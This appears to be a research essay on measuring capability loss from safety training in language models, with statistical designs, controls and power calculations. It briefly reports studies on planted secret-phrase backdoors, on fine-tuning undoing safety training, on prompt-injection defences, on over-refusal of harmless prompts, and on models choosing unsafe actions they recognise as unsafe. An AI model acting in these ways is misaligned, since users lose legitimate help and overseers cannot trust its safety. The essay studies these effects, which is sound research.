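Suppose a judge marks an essay from 0 to 4. In the low band, which contains 60% of the later checkpoint's runs, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.5. In the high band, which contains the other 40%, it falls from 3.0 to 2.8. The weighted mean difference is 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.26. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the effect size is −0.22. Under the cut-offs that Maeda and Lu use, a statistically significant effect is intermediate if its absolute size is at least 0.17 and large if it is at least 0.25, so this one is intermediate if it is significant. An analyst can test significance with Mantel's extension of the Mantel-Haenszel test to ordered scores, which Thayer and Zwick (1994) discuss in *Evaluation of the Magnitude of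 Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items*.

The calculation treats the judge's marks as correct. If the judge marks down the later checkpoint's style, the essay will show DIF even when the checkpoint's content is just as good.

### Testing a whole format at once

Small losses on single items can add up to a large loss for a format. An item with an ETS value of −0.9 belongs to category A, but its success rate could still fall from 50% to about 40%. Ten such items would lower the total score by almost one full item. To detect this, an analyst can score all the written items as a bundle and compare the totals of test-takers with similar anchor scores. SIBTEST, which Shealy and Stout published in 1993, works this way.

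Effects within a bundle can also cancel out. Safety training might make some written items easier by teaching a model to follow the required answer format, but it might also teach the model to refuse others. The bundle might then show no DIF even though performance on many of its items had changed. An evaluator therefore needs results for both the bundle and its items.

### What the anchor items decide

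DIF is always relative to the anchors. Suppose a test has equal numbers of multiple-choice and written items. After safety training, the log-odds of success fall by 0.2 on every multiple-choice item and by 1.0 on every written item. The same data support three descriptions:

| Anchor items | Change in ability | DIF on multiple-choice items | DIF on written items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple-choice items | −0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
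| Written items | −1.0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| All items | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

In every row, the change in ability and the DIF add up to the same observed losses. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows that this ambiguity is general. An analyst can move any constant from the ability difference to the DIF effects without changing how well the model fits, so more data cannot resolve the ambiguity without a further assumption.

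The choice of anchor items can determine whether analysts detect a format-specific loss. Each written item has an ETS value of −1.9 with multiple-choice anchors, large enough for category C, but −0.9 with all items as anchors, in which case every item on the test falls into category A. Refining the matching by removing flagged items and starting again, a common practice reviewed in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012), would not help with all items as anchors because the first round flags nothing.

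*Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of recent methods, describes a way to avoid choosing anchors in advance. The analyst picks the description with the smallest total DIF, assuming that most items have none. This means picking the first row of the table if there are four multiple-choice items and two written ones, and the second row if there are two multiple-choice items and four written ones. With equal numbers, all three rows tie. The method therefore treats the format with more items as normal, which is a poor basis for deciding which format safety training has affected.

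An equal loss on every item causes no DIF. If the log-odds fell by 0.5 on every item, the analysis would estimate a 0.5 drop in ability and no DIF, whichever items served as anchors. An evaluator who reported only DIF would miss this loss, so a DIF analysis cannot replace the ordinary comparison of scores.

Safety training may affect even the multiple-choice anchors, for example by making a model prefer the letter A or by shortening its reasoning in a way that helps it reject tempting options. Any such change shifts the estimated DIF of every written item. If the anchors became 0.3 harder in log-odds for reasons unrelated to ability, the analysis would underestimate the loss on written items by 0.3.

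### Checkpoints are not groups of students

DIF analysis relies on differences in ability among students to match them. A checkpoint is a single test-taker, so if it takes the same test 200 times, starting afresh for each question, its ability is the same every time. The runs' scores differ only by chance, so matching runs by anchor score just groups them by chance differences.

The worked example is therefore very unlikely to have come from one pair of checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint answered the item correctly in 40% of low-band runs and 80% of high-band runs. If its answers to separate questions were independent, the two rates would be about the same. A gap that large requires test-takers of different ability, such as many different models.

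Two hundred repeated runs show quite precisely how often one model solves one question, but they don't show whether safety training would affect other models in the same way. If an analyst counts the runs as 200 independent test-takers, the standard error reflects only the uncertainty in that one model's success rate on that question.

No one appears to have published a DIF analysis of checkpoints before and after safety training. The closest research applies to language models item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties.

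### The same items in different languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares translated versions of the same questions. The study tested 102 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 103 models on MMLU questions in seven. The analysis treats each language version of a test as a group, and the same models take every version.

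They call classical DIF "ill-defined" in this setting because it requires groups of equal ability, but the language itself affects models' overall performance. Safety training causes the same difficulty, because the same models are compared before and after it, and the training may change both their ability and how the items work.

Dhar and colleagues therefore used anchor questions instead of assuming equal ability. For the mathematics test, they chose the 63 problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these to put English and each of the other languages on a common scale, then tested the remaining 187. On average, 48% of these problems and 32% of the tested MMLU questions showed significant DIF relative to English. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

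This is good evidence that a change in overall difficulty can hide large changes in individual items. But stable rankings do not prove that the anchors were unaffected. If every anchor became equally harder in Swahili, their order would stay the same, and the analysis would attribute the change to Swahili being harder overall. An evaluator who chose anchors by the same rule could miss any damage that safety training did to all of them equally.

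Dhar and colleagues also split the 102 models into halves and estimated the item properties separately in each. For discrimination, which measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average. They consider this strong, but it leaves a lot of noise in the estimate for any single item. They tested DIF only in difficulty, partly because they had too few models to test guessing item by item.

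### Guessing and refusals as properties of an item

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied a richer model to 12 language models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks:

chance of success = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(ability − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. The guessing rate *c* is the success rate of a very weak model, and the ceiling *d* is the success rate of a very strong one. If safety training made models refuse a fifth of written questions at random, *d* would fall from 1 to 0.8.

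Ignoring *c* can create false DIF between formats. Suppose a model answers a hard written question correctly 20% of the time, and its ability then falls by 1 on the log-odds scale, lowering its success rate to 8%. If the same question had four options and the model guessed blindly when it didn't know the answer, its success rate would fall from 40% to 31%. The log-odds fall by 1.0 in the written format but by only 0.38 in multiple choice. A simple analysis with multiple-choice anchors would give the written version an ETS value of about −1.5, near the border between categories B and C, although the model lost the same ability in both formats.

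Zhou and colleagues' results partly confirm that guessing depends on format. The three benchmarks with the highest average guessing rates, ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, are all multiple choice. But GPQA Diamond, also multiple choice, had a lower rate than HumanEval, where models write code, so the estimated rate must reflect more than blind guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may have seen individual items with unusually high rates during training.

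Twelve models are also very few, because the method estimates four properties of each item from just 12 right-or-wrong results. When Zhou and colleagues refitted it on random subsets of the items, the new estimates correlated with the originals at between 0.74 and 0.95. They used the same 12 models each time, so this doesn't show that 12 other models would give similar estimates. Adding items also requires retraining the whole system, which would be inconvenient for a study that introduces written versions of existing questions.

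### Using many pairs of checkpoints

The most direct remedy is to collect many models, each with checkpoints from before and after safety training. The models provide real variation in ability, and the results can apply beyond a single system. Maeda and Lu say that differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of students needs hundreds, if not thousands, of people per group. Few evaluators could collect that many pairs of checkpoints.

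The pairing helps because each model serves as its own comparison. The ordinary Mantel-Haenszel test ignores the pairing, but an analyst can use it by counting the models that lost a given item (right before safety training, wrong after) and those that gained it. With 30 pairs, 9 losses and 3 gains would be only weak evidence that the item had become harder, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Thirty pairs may be enough to compare whole formats, but they are too few to reliably identify which items became harder, especially when an evaluator tests hundreds at once.

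### Treating items as a sample

A different approach is to model the items as a random sample from a larger pool. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, used it to find out which symptoms antidepressants improve. For a safety tax, with "after" and "written" equal to 1 where they apply and 0 otherwise, their model becomes

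log-odds = ability + easiness of item + β × after + γ × after × written + ζ × after

The coefficient β is the average loss on multiple-choice items, and γ is the additional loss on written ones, which is the format-specific loss. Each item's ζ is its deviation from the average for its format. Gilbert and colleagues point out that such deviations are equivalent to uniform DIF caused by the treatment. In the earlier example with multiple-choice anchors, β would be −0.2 and γ would be −0.8.

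Gilbert and colleagues analysed 5,313 patients in 24 trials, using a depression scale with 17 items. The drugs helped on average, but the effect varied between items by almost as much as its average size. Most of this variation came from larger effects on six core symptoms, which grouped together much as written questions would in a test of capability. In simulations, ignoring differences between items made standard errors up to 50% too small. A study of safety training that ignored them could therefore easily mistake the effect of a few unusual questions for an effect of format. Gilbert and colleagues also extended the model to scores with several levels, so it could handle answers graded by a judge.

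The model still uses multiple-choice items as the reference, so it doesn't solve the anchor problem. It also assumes the same average loss for every language model, which is unrealistic. Chen and colleagues' revised defence against prompt injection, for example, raised one model's AgentDojo score by 25 points and lowered three others slightly. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) tested a related item-response model that also assumes a constant effect. When the simulated effect varied from person to person, the estimates became substantially biased. An evaluator with several pairs of checkpoints should let the loss differ between models. With only one pair, the results may apply to new questions, but the evaluator has no basis for applying them to new models.

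### Counting items gained and lost

The simplest remedy needs only one pair of checkpoints and no estimate of ability. The evaluator records which items the model got right before and wrong after, and which it got wrong before and right after. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the relation to the ordinary score:

change in score = 100 × (items gained − items lost) / number of items

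If a model goes from 700 to 680 correct answers out of 1,000, it may have lost 20 items and gained none, or lost 150 and gained 130. The safety tax is 2 points either way. In the second case, the model failed 21% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but the two scores alone are not enough to calculate that.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counted such changes in nearly 30 combinations of model and further training. When base models were trained to follow instructions or to reason, losses were generally low to moderate, with more in culture and general knowledge. The same training often brought larger gains in mathematics. An average over all subjects would hide much of this. However, the study did not isolate safety training, and it used only multiple-choice answers, so it can't show a difference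 between formats.

Harmon and colleagues also correct for lucky guesses, which can look like knowledge that the model later lost. With *k* options, they estimate the share of items lost by chance as

(1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, the formula gives a correction of 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2% of all items. A raw loss of 10% would become 8%, though the paper's own example gives about 6%. The formula corrects gains by the same amount, so the net change in score stays the same.

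Even without guessing, answers change for reasons unrelated to safety. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) followed models through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and found that they often alternated between right and wrong answers to the same question. Up to 25% of a benchmark's questions had been solved at an earlier checkpoint but not at the last one. Harmon and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, so testing an unchanged model twice would have produced some gains and losses. A table of lost items therefore needs a control, at minimum a second run of the earlier checkpoint.

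The evaluator can ask each question in both formats and keep those the model answered correctly in both before safety training. Suppose that after training it fails 30 of them only in writing, 8 only in multiple choice, and 12 in both. Some of its correct multiple-choice answers to the 30 may be lucky guesses. With four options, a model that no longer knows an answer will still guess correctly a quarter of the time, so 12 failures in both formats suggest about 4 more questions that it failed in writing but guessed correctly in multiple choice. That leaves 26 against 8, which is still a clear difference between the formats. The evaluator should then read the replies to the failed questions, because the counts don't show whether the model refused, made mistakes or wrote answers that the scoring program rejected.

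## A before-and-after comparison that could settle the question

No published study appears to have tested a model on the same content in all three formats before and after safety training. The SecAlign study of Llama-3.3-70B covered all three formats but used unrelated tests in each, so the difference between its MMLU and AgentDojo losses could come from content or difficulty as well as format.

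Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest precedent for comparing multiple choice with writing, in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They used DPO to make four open models prefer safe replies to harmful requests. All four kept their average scores on a suite of closed-ended tests, but Llama-3.1-70B's score fell sharply on a version of MMLU where the model sees the options and writes out a reply. It had also begun to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

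We would expect this if multiple choice hid a loss. But the written score measured how many word sequences a reply shared with the correct answer, so a correct reply in a new style would also lose points, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues point out. The two suites also contained different questions. A better study would have to separate refusals, changes of wording and lost knowledge on the same questions.

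### Matching the content

Multiple-choice and written versions of a question are fairly easy to match. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) kept the 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions that still make sense without their answer options. Researchers should do this filtering before they see any results, and should not change the wording or the correct answer.

Agentic tasks are the hardest part of the design. The fuel workbook demands much more than the conversion in the fuel question, so a loss on the workbook alone could have several causes. One solution is to start from the task and build versions that add one demand at a time:

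| Version | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The relevant rows as text, and four possible totals | Pick the total |
| Free response | The same rows | Write the total |
| Single action | The same rows, and a tool that fills in a cell | Put the total in the right cell |
| Full task | The workbook and the original instruction | Find the rows, convert the units and save the total |

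A loss that appears in the single action but not in free response must come from using the tool. One that appears only in the full task comes from searching, noticing or the number of steps.

Several benchmarks already contain parts of this comparison. *APTBench* (2025) turns successful runs of agentic tasks into multiple-choice and text-completion questions, which people then check. Successful runs probably contain few serious mistakes, so these questions may barely test whether a model can recover from errors. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) pairs each decision an agent faces with factual questions about the same situation, including sets of questions whose answers determine the right action. A model that answers every question in such a set correctly but still acts wrongly has failed to combine the facts.

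A single run can also produce both kinds of result. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026), agents answered 454 questions about the code they were working on, across 255 programming tasks. Four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of them correctly. Using the same method on checkpoints from before and after safety training could show whether an agent understands the code less well or only completes fewer tasks. The questions might help the agent, so half of the runs should leave them out.

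A task's pass rate also depends on the files and materials supplied with it. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), replacing one expert's selection with another's changed the pass rate on the same task by 6.6 points on average. Both checkpoints would work with the same materials, so an effect that is equal for both would cancel, but each task should have at least two versions with different materials in case the effect is unequal. The measured loss also depends on how success is checked. Sun and colleagues note that the original AgentAlign paper reported minimal loss of usefulness on the harmless tasks of a misuse benchmark. They found a much larger loss on BFCL, which checks the final state of the environment.

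### A control trained on harmless data

Any further training can change a model's scores, whatever the examples contain. The study therefore needs two copies of the starting checkpoint. One receives safety training, and the other, the control, receives the same amount of training on harmless examples. The effect of the safety content is then

(before − safety copy) − (before − control) = control − safety copy

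If the starting checkpoint scores 80%, the control 74% and the safety copy 71%, the safety tax as usually measured is 9 points. Six of those points come from any training of this kind, and only three from the safety content. The starting score cancels out of the formula, but it is needed to show that the harmless training also lowered performance.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) built such a control to study differences between languages. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. They then trained one copy, the control, on 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the other on 20,000 safety examples. A judge model compared the two copies' replies to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and a 50% preference rate would mean no difference. It preferred the control's reply 57.9% of the time in English and 41.6% of the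 time on average in four other languages. Safety training therefore made replies less helpful in English and more helpful, on average, in the other four languages.

That is the opposite of the paper's main finding, that capability usually falls more in languages other than English, although it matches the result for the larger Qwen3-32B. The control was also flawed because its extra examples covered all six languages while the safety examples were only in English, so the copies also differed in which languages they were trained on. In a study of formats, the harmless examples should match the safety examples in language, length and layout. If only the control were trained on exam questions, it would have an unfair advantage on exams.

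The main experiments in the same paper show how to separate capability loss from safety training from gaps that existed before it. A model may write worse Thai than English for reasons unrelated to safety, so Yoon and colleagues compared each released model with a version of itself whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They did this separately in each language, then compared the differences. They also checked whether the removal had hurt performance on ordinary tasks more in some languages than in English. The average discrepancy was only 0.56 to 1.93 points, depending on the model.

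The same subtraction works for formats:

format-specific loss = (control − safety copy, written) − (control − safety copy, multiple choice)

Suppose the control scores 85% on multiple choice and 70% in writing, and the safety-trained copy scores 83% and 62%. The control already scores 15 points lower in writing. Safety training lowers the multiple-choice score by 2 points and the written score by 8, so the format-specific loss is 6 points.

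Yoon and colleagues used dangerous-sounding prompts because ordinary benchmarks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. A study of formats should include both ordinary and dangerous-sounding questions, such as general chemistry and toxicology, and report the results separately. If it used only ordinary questions, it could miss the refusals that users in medicine or computer security would meet.

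### Comparing at a fixed level of safety

DirectRefusal reduced s1.1-32B's ability far more than SafeChain did, but it also made the model much safer. SafeChain may do less damage for the same gain in safety, or it may have done less damage only because it improved safety less. To find out, someone would have to train the model to the same level of safety with each method and compare how much ability it loses.

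Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines a capability cost of this kind, the ability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target, but does not measure it. The paper measures the effort of reaching the target instead. Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same method at every size. The effort was the amount of training needed to bring a type of bad answer below a set rate and keep it there at the next check, with MMLU staying within 2 points of its starting value. Canale then estimated how the computing power needed grows with the number of parameters *N*:

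computing power needed ∝ *N*^exponent

| Behaviour to correct | Target | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| False answers | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Power-seeking and similar answers | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

With an exponent of 0.48, a model ten times as large needs about three times the computing power. Each example takes about ten times as much computing power to process, so the larger model needs fewer examples. Canale concludes that the effort grows more slowly than model size for the first two behaviours and leaves the third undecided. A reanalysis of older data on making small text classifiers resist attacks gave an exponent of 0.60. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. When the trainer knew the phrase, between 128 and 256 examples removed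 the behaviour at every model size, but when the trainer did not, it remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

These results are a good reason not to give every model the same thousand refusals, which could be far too many for one and too few for another. But the exponents depend on how the target is set. When Canale set the target at half of each model's own rate of false answers instead of at 10%, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with all other rules unchanged. The tests also used only two-choice questions, and the only check on ability was MMLU, so a model could have stayed within 2 points on MMLU while losing far more in writing.

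Researchers could stop the safety training once the rate of harmful replies to new attacks falls below, say, 5% and stays there at the next check. The control would stop after the same number of examples. Canale also recommends limits on refusals of harmless prompts and on lost capability. This study should set a loose limit on refusals, because a model that refuses everything is not usefully safe, but it should not limit lost capability, because that would exclude the runs with the largest losses.

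Safety also needs measuring in more than one format. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact, such as whether a policy allows or forbids an upload. The fact changed six models' verdicts by 53 to 73 percentage points when they judged whether the action was safe, but changed their choices by only 2 to 42 points when they decided what to do next. GLM-4.7-Flash called 59% of the unsafe actions unsafe but chose 98% of them when free to act. A checkpoint may therefore meet its safety target when answering questions but fall far short of it when acting as an agent.

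### Practice on the answer format

Safety training might make a model worse at following a test's format without affecting its knowledge of the subject. To remove this difference, researchers can give both the original and the safety-trained copy practice questions in that format before testing them.

In *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) tried this on ten checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small model that had not learned to follow instructions. The final checkpoint got 24.7% on a school science test when scored by answer letters, no better than guessing. After 32,000 practice questions from two other datasets, it got 57.9%. Accuracy after practice rose steadily from early checkpoints to late ones, while the usual methods showed little or no progress.

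The effect also appears in stronger models and on questions that require written answers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the same computing power, newer models beat older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and by 19.1 on GSM8K, which requires written answers. After all the models had trained on the same relevant examples, both gaps shrank to 0.5 points. Many reported safety taxes are smaller than the differences this training removed.

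The practice examples have to be varied. When Bunn and colleagues used a single dataset of four-option questions about everyday situations, the model scored 15% on a trivial copying test with ten options. When they added a second dataset, it scored 85%. Accuracy also kept rising up to 50,000 practice examples, so the model may have been learning more than the layout. In a safety study, practice could therefore restore some of the lost ability and hide the loss.

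Practice can also weaken the safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can undo much of it, so researchers would have to measure safety again afterwards. A method from the company Aleph Alpha may be less disruptive, since it leaves the model's weights frozen and trains only ten small vectors for about 80 steps. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes another method, which needs no training data and made model rankings on GSM8K agree much better with those on MathQA, a multiple-choice benchmark.

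The safest plan is to test both copies of the model with and without practice. If a format-specific loss disappears after light practice that doesn't change the weights, the safety-trained copy had probably become worse at handling that format.

### Scoring without knowing the checkpoint

The judge, whether a person or a model, should see the replies in random order without knowing which copy wrote them. The judge and the instructions must stay the same throughout. A judge may still recognise a safety-trained model by its cautious style, so for questions with short answers it helps to extract the answer first and judge only that.

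The researchers should score each reply as correct, wrong, refused or invalid, because the bounds on lost ability described earlier require separate counts. For agentic tasks, they should also distinguish runs that finished with a wrong result from runs that reached the step limit. Li and Zhao's results do not clearly make this distinction.

A written answer can become less practical or complete while staying correct. When both of Yoon and colleagues' models answered a question, the judge's preference depended mostly on how practical and complete the answers were. A short answer key cannot measure these qualities, so they need a separate rating.

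### The statistical model

For multiple choice and writing, the simplest model is

chance of success = item + *a* × written + *b* × safety + *c* × written × safety

"Written" is 1 for the written version and 0 for multiple choice, and "safety" is 1 for the safety copy and 0 for the control. The item term is the control's success rate on that item in multiple choice. In the earlier example, *a* is −15 points, the gap that already existed between written and multiple-choice scores, and *b* is −2 points, the change in multiple choice. The interaction *c* is −6 points, the extra change in writing. Agentic tasks have separate *a* and *c* terms.

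Researchers can fit the same model to the log-odds of success, but the two versions may disagree about which format lost more:

| Format | Control | Safety copy | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple choice | 95% | 91% | 4 | 0.63 |
| Written | 55% | 49% | 6 | 0.24 |

Writing scores fell by more points, but the share of wrong answers on multiple choice nearly doubled, from 5% to 9%. Near the top of the scale, a change of a few points is a large change in the odds. Points are easier to relate to what users experience, while log-odds account for how little room a very high score has to move.

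The disagreement mostly goes away if the control does about equally well in both formats, so it helps to choose items on which it does. The researchers should use separate trial runs to choose them, because items on which the control scores unusually well in one run tend to produce lower scores in the next by chance alone. They should also correct for guessing and announce in advance which scale decides the main result. A format-specific loss that appears on only one scale is weak evidence.

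The statistical model also needs a term for differences between training runs. In Canale's study, the one planned run that trained the 72-billion-parameter model not to agree with users met its target only at the largest amount of training. Two later runs, identical except for their random seed, needed 128 to 256 examples. With one safety copy and one control, researchers could easily mistake a chance difference like this for an effect of format, however many items they used.

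### How many items the study needs

For each item, the researchers calculate the loss in writing minus the loss in multiple choice. With one attempt per version, this number lies between −2 and 2, and for most items it will be 0. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given average difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need

number of items = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / difference to detect)²

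Suppose the standard deviation is 0.49, as it would be if about 24% of items changed in one format but not the other. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes (2.80 × 0.49 / 0.03)², or about 2,100 items. The 198 questions of GPQA Diamond could detect only a difference of about 10 points. The assumed 0.49 should be replaced with a value measured in a small pilot.

| Study | Items needed to detect 3 points |
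|---|---:|
| One comparison between two formats | 2,100 |
| All three comparisons between formats, with a stricter threshold for each | 2,800 |
| Five items from each workbook, with results that correlate at 0.2 | 3,800 |
| Four attempts at each item, if half the variance is chance between attempts | 1,300 |

MMLU-Pro has more than enough convertible questions for any of these, but nobody has thousands of matched agentic tasks. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can partly make up for the shortage. Writing many items from a few workbooks helps much less, because results on items from the same workbook tend to rise and fall together. For example, Canale's 2,000 test items on agreeing with users came from only 55 different questions.

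### Showing that there is no loss

A study that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none. If the measured format-specific loss on the 198 questions were 2 points, the 95% interval would run from −4.8 to 8.8 points, which includes both no loss and a serious one.

To claim that two losses are equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, say 3 points, and can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and 3. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With 2,100 items, the interval extends about 1.8 points either side of the estimate, so the observed difference must be smaller than about 1.2 points. If the true difference is zero, the study has a 75% chance of showing equivalence, and about 2,300 items would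 raise this to 80%. With 198 items, equivalence is impossible to show because the interval extends 5.7 points either way and cannot fit between −3 and 3.

Canale applied the same logic to the exponents. Canale would conclude that effort grows in proportion to model size only if the entire interval lay between 0.9 and 1.1. The estimate for agreeing with users, 0.89, was close to that range, but its interval was much too wide, so Canale called the result undetermined.

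### What each view predicts

With a margin of 3 points, the competing views make different predictions:

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training costs ability in every format | Similar losses in all formats after correcting for guessing | A clear loss in one format and a loss equivalent to zero in another |
| Multiple choice hides losses in writing | A larger loss in writing, especially compared with option scoring | A clear loss in writing and an equivalent one in multiple choice |
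| Losses are largest over many steps | A larger loss in full tasks than in single actions, increasing with the number of steps | The same loss in single actions and long tasks |
| The test procedure creates the difference | No difference after practice, blind scoring and separate counts of refusals and invalid replies | More wrong answers in one format even after these corrections |
| The formats measure different abilities | Models that rank differently across formats on matched items, beyond random error | Nearly the same ranking in every format, and the same relation between formats in controls and safety copies |

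Testing the prediction in the last row requires many models, since two copies of one model cannot show how abilities vary. The other predictions can be tested on a single model, but only if its safety training causes a loss somewhere, because steady scores would not help to choose between the views. The study should therefore include a method known to cause large losses, such as DirectRefusal, alongside a gentler one.

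The comparison would leave the question open in one case, if all the extra loss on written answers consisted of refusals. That result would fit both the view that multiple choice hides losses and the view that the procedure creates them. People who hold these views would then disagree only about whether a refusal is lost ability.

### Cheaper versions of the study

Leaving out the agentic tasks would save the most work. A comparison of multiple choice and writing could use existing questions and one open model, and training would cost little. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the cost at about $3 for a model with 8 billion parameters and $20 for one with 72 billion. Their 270 training runs took 45 hours in total, while the safety tests took 1,029 hours. A control and several repeated runs are worth keeping because they add little to the training cost, although each extra copy of the model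 also needs testing.

Researchers could also test existing checkpoints instead of training new models. OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 have public checkpoints from successive training stages, which Zahraei and colleagues used to track the rise in refusals. Testing these checkpoints in two question formats would show whether scores in the two formats diverge as training proceeds. It would not show that safety training caused any divergence, because each stage also trains the model on other things and there is no control.

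For models without such checkpoints, researchers can instead use Yoon and colleagues' method of removing the tendency to refuse. It works only on models with public weights and measures only part of the loss. If safety training erased some of a model's chemistry knowledge, removing its refusals would not restore that knowledge. Both versions would lack it, so the comparison would show no loss.

A small agentic study is worthwhile when the expected loss is large. A study that paired each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a matching question could detect a difference of about 14 points under the same assumptions. That threshold is far too high for most safety training, but the collapse that SecAlign's original version caused in Llama-3.3-70B would easily have exceeded it.
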